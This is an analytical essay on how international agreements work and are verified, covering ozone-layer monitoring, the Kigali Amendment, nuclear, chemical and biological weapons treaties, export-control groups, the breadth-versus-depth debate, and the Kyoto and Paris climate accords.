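Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. The researchers ran weather models backward to estimate that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

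China increased inspections and acted against illegal producers. Two papers in Nature reported in 2021 that global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise by 2019. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* later reported the same finding from the 2022 assessment.

The episode is good evidence that, under favourable conditions, outsiders can catch cheating without entering a country. Illegal users could hide their factories, but the gas still escaped into the air, and two sensitive stations happened to be downwind. Even so, more than five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. Nobody could locate the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have few monitoring stations. The measurements identified a region rather than individual factories, so stopping the emissions still depended on the Chinese authorities.

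A similar discrepancy exists for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making other chemicals. Atmospheric measurements show more of it than countries report. In November 2026 members encouraged one another to share data about it voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, most of which would be in the global South. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

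### Was ozone an easy case?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known explanation of the protocol's success in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argued that the United States supported the ozone agreement and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because the first was a bargain for Americans and the second was not. He relied on official estimates for ozone and an economic model for Kyoto:

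| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| The same cuts by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |

Most of the estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, and economists disagree about how to value those. But the estimated benefit to the United States of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so it would still have come out ahead if the estimate had been 50 times too high. The United States, at least, did not face a prisoners' dilemma, because it gained by acting even if other countries did not.

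Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of all CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions substantially by 1989, before the protocol required it, in a pattern that fits governments pursuing their own interests. But some companies may have acted early because they expected the treaty.

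About 62 percent of the United States' expected benefit in these figures depended on other countries taking part. The US interest in acting does not explain why countries with less to gain, or with plans to expand their use of CFCs, also joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gave much of the credit to the treaty's design, especially its trade restrictions, which changed what a country could expect to gain by staying out.

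Substitutes for CFCs were not readily available in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Customers had little reason to buy a more expensive chemical until the protocol limited the supply of cheap CFCs. Electronics companies, which cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, soon developed other cleaning methods and ways of soldering that needed no cleaning.

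Eugenie Dugoua tested this explanation in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021). She compared patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with those about similar chemicals that the protocol did not affect. Work on the substitutes increased sharply after 1987 relative to the comparison group. Her result is strong evidence against the view that the treaty merely endorsed substitutes industry had already invented. It does not show that a treaty can always lead to a substitute, since chemists in 1987 already had promising molecules to work on.

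Ozone was an easy case for the United States and a few other rich countries, which had good reasons to start. Getting everyone else to join was harder, and the treaty's design seems to have mattered more at that point. Sunstein's account and Barrett's are compatible if they explain different stages of the agreement's growth.

### The Kigali Amendment

A later change to the protocol offers a partial test, because it brought the same machinery to a problem without the same benefits. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap a great deal of heat. Consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, when governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce it. According to Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), they adopted these timetables:

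| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from each country's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Developing countries with a later start, including India | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. The secretariat expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

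Most countries have joined the Kigali Amendment, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks the protocol's design can work on climate change. They joined even though cutting HFCs does not prevent skin cancer and each country gets only part of the climate benefit. Most also joined well before the amendment's ban on trade with non-members begins in 2033, although some may have been planning ahead for it.

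But conditions for limiting HFCs were also favourable. The secretariat notes that substitutes already existed for many uses, and American chemical companies that sold newer refrigerants lobbied for the amendment. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, a majority no limit on carbon dioxide has come close to receiving. Governments also already had a fund, expert panels and decades of experience with the same industries.

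Paying for the reductions has become more contentious. Experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The experts assumed that every developing country still outside the amendment would ratify it, which they admitted was optimistic. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, a little over half the lower estimate. Only $360 million of that is new, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The secretariat calls the total adequate. The unspent money suggests that more than a shortage of funds is slowing the work.

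## What have weapons agreements achieved without every country?

Every country has joined the ozone agreement, but some have stayed out of each major treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments also find it harder to give up a weapon than a refrigerant. They can't buy a harmless substitute for a bomb, and they may lose a war if a rival secretly keeps one. They have dealt with these problems in quite different ways:

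| Treaty | Membership | Main duty | How members check one another | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Over 120 countries, but not France or China | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | With their own instruments | The founders moved their tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 countries, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | No new nuclear-armed countries | International inspectors | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
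| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 countries, but not Israel | No biological weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 countries, but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea | No chemical weapons, and destruction of existing ones | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but Syria hid some weapons |
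| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 179 ratifications, but nine required countries are missing | No nuclear explosions anywhere | A global sensor network, with inspections once the treaty takes effect | Not in force, though only North Korea has openly tested this century |

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. International concern about radioactive fallout grew quickly in those years, according to the United Nations. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests.

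The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check a ban on underground nuclear tests. The seismometers of the time often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties, says in its *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* that the two sides settled for a limited ban because of this dispute.

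Negotiators in Moscow finished the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days once they had set underground tests aside. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect with aircraft, and satellites can detect the flash. Each government could therefore monitor the others' tests without sending anyone onto their territory.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only its three founders to ratify it, and it took effect in October 1963. France and China refused to join. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China tested its first in 1964. A ban on atmospheric tests would have hindered them far more than the three founders, which had already carried out hundreds between them. President Kennedy offered to help France with its nuclear program if it signed, but President de Gaulle declined.

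The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) add up to these totals, in which "atmospheric" includes a few tests under water:

| | Atmospheric, 1945–1963 | Atmospheric, 1964–1996 | Underground, 1945–1963 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet Union and Britain | 457 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

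The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected people's health even though two nuclear powers did not join. Fallout accumulates, as carbon dioxide does, so ending most atmospheric tests removed most of the danger. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the average person's yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive substance in fallout, peaked in 1962 and had fallen to about 1/700 of that level by 1999.

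The treaty did much less to restrain the arms race. Its three founders tested more often afterwards, about 41 times a year from 1964 to 1992 compared with 31 from 1945 to 1963. Underground testing was more expensive, but it still let them develop new warheads.

France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France carried out its last atmospheric test the following year. China carried out its last in 1980. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* cites strong evidence that Israel, probably with South Africa's cooperation, tested a bomb in the atmosphere in 1979. Both countries belonged to the treaty, so such a test would have violated it, but no government has officially concluded that the event was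 a nuclear test.

### A treaty that 44 countries must ratify

After the Cold War, governments returned to the tests they had left out of the 1963 ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions everywhere. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organization preparing to run it. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 specific countries must all ratify it first and some have not.

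Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains how negotiators chose the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. They wrote the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and listed every member of the conference that had nuclear power stations or research reactors. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

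The nuclear test ban treaty can take effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. This rule was sensibly meant to spare governments from giving up tests while a rival could still carry them out. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including India, although India had said it would not sign. But the rule gave each of the 44 countries a veto. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify was only about 10 percent. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was much easier to meet because it required ratification by countries that together accounted for a set share of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and different combinations of countries could reach that share.

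One country's refusal to ratify a treaty can also give another an excuse to withdraw its ratification. In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that it would hold back American weapons while other countries cheated undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

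Cheating has become harder since the Senate vote. The CTBTO plans a network of 337 facilities, and over 90 percent of them already work. Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground, and other instruments detect explosions in the oceans and very low-frequency sounds in the air. Air samplers detect radioactive particles and gases, which can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

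Very small nuclear explosions are still difficult to identify. In 2026 the United States accused China of setting one off at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the monitoring data as inconclusive and argues that the nine missing ratifications make the problem worse by ruling out on-site inspections.

Even if the treaty had taken effect without China, however, inspectors would have had no right to visit Lop Nur, because a treaty binds only its members. A lower threshold would have opened to inspection only the countries that have already ratified, and hardly anyone suspects most of those of secret testing. The main advantage might have been more pressure on the countries outside the treaty, but the governments that matter most have resisted such pressure for 30 years.

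The treaty also leaves room for argument because it does not define an explosion. Members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The Arms Control Association says the five original nuclear powers all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

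Open nuclear testing has still almost stopped. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and credits the treaty with creating a global norm against testing. The dates support this only in part. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began in 1994. France and China are better evidence for the treaty's influence, since both tested until 1996, the year it opened for signature.

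The norm against nuclear testing may not last. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that he had accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. By late September 2026 no American test had followed, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump had not repeated the statement.

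### How nuclear inspections work

A country can build a simple atomic bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. To stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, governments rely mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which those five would work toward disarmament and help the others use nuclear technology peacefully, while the others would never seek nuclear weapons. Many of the others complained that this was unequal, but most joined. France and China, two of the five, didn't join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs.

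Members without nuclear weapons must accept "safeguards" from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare its records with what they find, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The IAEA puts that amount at 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

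Inspections can miss material that a government never declares. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly in buildings near the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned the size of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The think tank CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from its first test.

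In 1992, inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's nuclear plant and found that it had produced plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. They asked to examine two waste sites, and North Korea refused. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, but then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the only member ever to do so, and tested a bomb in 2006.

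The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to look for undeclared material as well. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each country can choose to accept. Governments that accept it must report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force.

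The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, which leaves gaps where inspectors most need access. Syria never brought one into force, and the IAEA largely missed a suspected reactor there that Israel bombed in 2007. Iran applied the protocol for several years but stopped in 2021.

When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but any punishment is up to governments. In June 2025 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, including some the IAEA had been inspecting. Other governments could conclude that secret nuclear work is dangerous, or that accepting inspectors offers little protection from attack.

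The attacks were also a central dispute at the treaty's 2026 review conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks. On 22 May, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on reaching an agreed text.

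The 11th Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty still binds its members, because they extended it indefinitely in 1995. But they have not agreed on a plan for carrying it out since 2010, and Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime."

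### Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens could build them. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty see the small number as its main achievement, but the number might have stayed small without the treaty.

Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons. If only the other 90 join a treaty against them, no member will build one. The treaty will look completely effective even though it has not changed anyone's plans. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the motives that affect whether a country joins also affect whether it wants nuclear weapons.

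The simpler statistical studies can't rule it out, and their results conflict. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a count of 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb, and historians are often unsure when a secret program began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result.

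In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the selection problem. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. In this matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in any one year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

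This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but it depends on how well the matching accounts for what governments wanted, and a government with nuclear ambitions has strong reasons to hide them. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS finds this reassuring but says the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify.

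Individual cases suggest that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty often worked together with pressure from a powerful ally. In the mid-1970s, South Korea ratified the treaty and cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States pressed it to do both. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, so it might have given in without a treaty. But the treaty gave the United States a clear standard to demand, and later inspections made it harder for South Korea to reverse its decision.

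Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, including their own allies. That helps explain the early years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it explains less about why nearly all members have stayed in the three decades since the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty has probably made proliferation slower and riskier, but nobody can say how many of the countries without nuclear weapons would otherwise have them.

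### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons have similar memberships and ban whole classes of weapon for everyone. They differ most in verification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It required members to declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the work. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tons of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last declared by any member.

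OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve gas have legal uses. Members restrict trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the convention, much as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. American chemical companies stood to lose foreign sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention.

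If one member suspects another, it can request a "challenge inspection" at almost any site. The suspected country has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member has ever requested one. A government may fear that an inspection would find nothing and so clear a guilty country, or that others would respond by demanding inspections of its own sites.

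Syria showed the weakness of relying on countries to declare their own weapons programs, as Iraq had earlier with its nuclear program. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons program, far more than Syria had declared.

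Russia's record is also in dispute. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than a year later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States had already decided in 1969 to end its own biological weapons program, partly because its leaders saw little military use for such weapons, so it did not press for strict verification.

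The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons program. Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines, became the cover for much of it. At its height, the program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but had no right to visit. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a study in Science that plotted where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from a military microbiology site. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program who defected to Britain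 in 1989, had described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations ended without an agreement. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. They also worried that visits would expose companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological attack. Members set up a new working group on strengthening the convention in 2022, but it still has no system of inspections.

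The American objection is strong for a small, well-hidden laboratory but weaker for a program as large as the Soviet one. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for medical research. Their hosts denied everything, and the program continued, but the visits supported a defector's account enough for governments to press Soviet leaders about it.

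Timing may account for part of the difference between the two conventions. The European Leadership Network (2024) notes that governments designed the biological convention in a world divided between two superpowers and the chemical one when the United States was dominant. But the United States was still dominant in 2001, when the biological protocol failed. The difference between the weapons probably matters more. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses with tons of material that inspectors can weigh, while a country can grow germs when it needs them instead of storing them in bulk.

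### When suppliers act as a group

A small group of exporters can strengthen a broad treaty by refusing to sell to countries that do not follow the treaty's rules. Governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group now has 48 members, which agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. These guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

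In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the suppliers agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The five recognized nuclear powers were exempt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already required such safeguards of its other members, so the new condition mostly affected countries outside it. Those countries could no longer import reactors while keeping other facilities for weapons. By refusing sales, the suppliers could impose a penalty that the treaty lacked, and they relied on the IAEA for inspections.

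The group departed from this rule in September 2008, when it exempted India at the urging of the United States. India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and maintain its moratorium on testing. Supporters said this would bring more reactors under inspection in a country that had never spread its weapons technology. Critics said India could now fuel its power stations with imported uranium and save its own for bombs.

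The exemption replaced the treaty's general rule with the suppliers' judgment of one country. India got the main commercial benefit of the treaty without joining it or giving up its weapons. The decision also made it harder to object when others bent the rules. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that a deal made before it joined the group in 2004 already covered them.

A suppliers' group also loses control if buyers can go elsewhere. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold Iran, Libya and North Korea equipment and designs for enriching uranium, until governments exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Pakistan did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the network ordered parts from workshops in several countries. Some of those countries were members, so export controls had failed inside the group as well.

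The Australia Group coordinates controls on exports that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons. Australia brought 15 exporting countries together in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients legally from Western companies. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. If one member refuses to export something on the group's lists because the buyer might make weapons with it, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting that member first. This makes it harder for the buyer to get the same goods from another member.

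The Australia Group's export controls support the chemical convention much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They make weapons harder to build, while OPCW inspectors check what factories do with the chemicals they have. The biological convention has no verification system, so export controls have to make up for some of that gap. They can slow down a country that needs foreign fermenters or cultures, but they would have done little about the largest known violation, the Soviet weapons program, because the Soviet Union had its own laboratories, equipment and scientists.

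## Do agreements with more members ask less of them?

Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but its members have never agreed to allow inspections. Many political scientists think that the more governments an agreement has to satisfy, the less it can require of them. An agreement's breadth is the number of states it binds, and its depth is how much their behavior differs from what it would have been without the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has even more members and allows inspections, so greater breadth does not always mean less depth.

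### Why high compliance can mislead

Suppose a group of countries would emit 100 tons of a pollutant without a treaty, and that 40 tons would be best for the group. They sign a treaty that limits them to 95 tons and emit exactly that. Compliance is perfect, but the treaty has achieved only 5 of the 60 tons of cuts worth making, or about 8 percent.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that most treaties ask little of their members. They were responding to scholars such as Chayes and Chayes, who had found that governments usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra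 that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may write an easy treaty because they cannot enforce a demanding one.

In their model, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariff for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. If the cut is more than about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation does not deter cheating.

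The history of arms control partly fits this argument. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed their nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both had already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more demanding, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

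In trade, countries strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. A country that lost a case under GATT could block the ruling. When governments cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they created the WTO and gave up that veto. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing it.

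The argument is hard to test because nobody can list the demanding treaties that governments never tried to write. Downs and colleagues conceded that American and Soviet leaders agreed on deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War without strong enforcement, but argued that the Soviet collapse makes it unclear how much difference those treaties made. They also counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow, a label that fits its first years better than its later ones.

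### When more members weaken the rules

None of this yet explains why the number of members should matter. Suppose five countries each emit 100 tons, and the most they would agree to cut is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 tons. If every member must make the same cut, the most reluctant member sets the level:

| Members | Cut each makes under one common rule | Total under the common rule | Total if each makes its own largest cut |
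|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 105 |

Expanding from two members to five reduces the total cut by more than half if all members must follow a common rule, but each new member adds to the cut if duties can differ. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, made this point with a model in which self-interested states bargain over their policies. He concluded that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members adopt identical policies, and that for a broad class of problems it disappears once members can set their policies at different levels.

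This is a strong reply to the idea that agreements with more members must ask less of them, but giving members different duties has drawbacks. If a country's duty depends on how much it is willing to do, its government has a reason to seem unwilling. The most willing country may also refuse to do eight times as much as a commercial rival. And some rules lose their purpose if they vary between members. A ban on nuclear tests would achieve little if the most reluctant members could keep testing.

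Another solution is for the states keenest on cooperation to found the agreement and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that an agreement can become deeper this way. The European Union grew roughly like this, and new members had to accept the existing rules. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, also expect a trade-off between breadth and depth in a group's first trade agreement but not in its follow-up agreements.

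The kind of depth also matters. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, while offers of assistance attracted members. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not seem to deter countries from joining. That is encouraging, but governments may accept penalties because they don't expect anyone to use them.

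### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators have tried both binding limits for some countries and voluntary targets for all. The Kyoto Protocol gave each rich or former communist country its own emissions limit for 2008 to 2012. The EU had to cut emissions to 8 percent below their 1990 level, Russia could return to its 1990 level, and Iceland could emit 10 percent more than in 1990. Developing countries could join without any limit, and nearly all did.

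These differing duties made the protocol broad but helped keep the United States out. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would limit American emissions without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

Without the United States, the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it, which Russia did after the EU backed its bid to join the WTO. Russia gave up little by ratifying, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken its emissions about a third below the 1990 level. Canada's emissions were far above its limit, and it withdrew in 2012, which spared it from buying permits to cover the excess.

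Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen reported in 2016 that all 36 countries that kept their limits throughout the first period had complied, nine of them using permits or credits from elsewhere. Full compliance is weak evidence of how much the protocol required of them. To measure its effect, researchers have compared countries with limits to weighted combinations of similar countries without them. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found little evidence that the limits reduced emissions, while Nada Maamoun (2019) estimated a reduction of about 7 percent. Countries with limits produced no more than about a quarter of the world's emissions by then, so even the higher estimate amounts to less than 2 percent of the global total.

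Japan and Russia refused new emissions limits for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those limits took effect on the period's last day.

The Paris Agreement requires every member to submit a climate plan, report on its progress and submit a more ambitious plan every five years, but a government faces no penalty for missing its target. By 2025 only Iran, Libya and Yemen were outside the agreement. Yet only 60 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. About two-thirds of countries had submitted new plans by October 2026.

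The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A country needs only to give a year's notice to leave the convention.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures how far the Paris pledges fall short. World emissions were 58.4 billion tons in 2025, according to its latest assessment, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) excerpts:

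| | Cut in world emissions from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| If countries carry out their pledges in full | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 24% |
| Needed to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 45% |

Even if countries meet all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign help, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tons above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. A separate UN report six days later estimated that the latest pledges would cut emissions by only 6 percent by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

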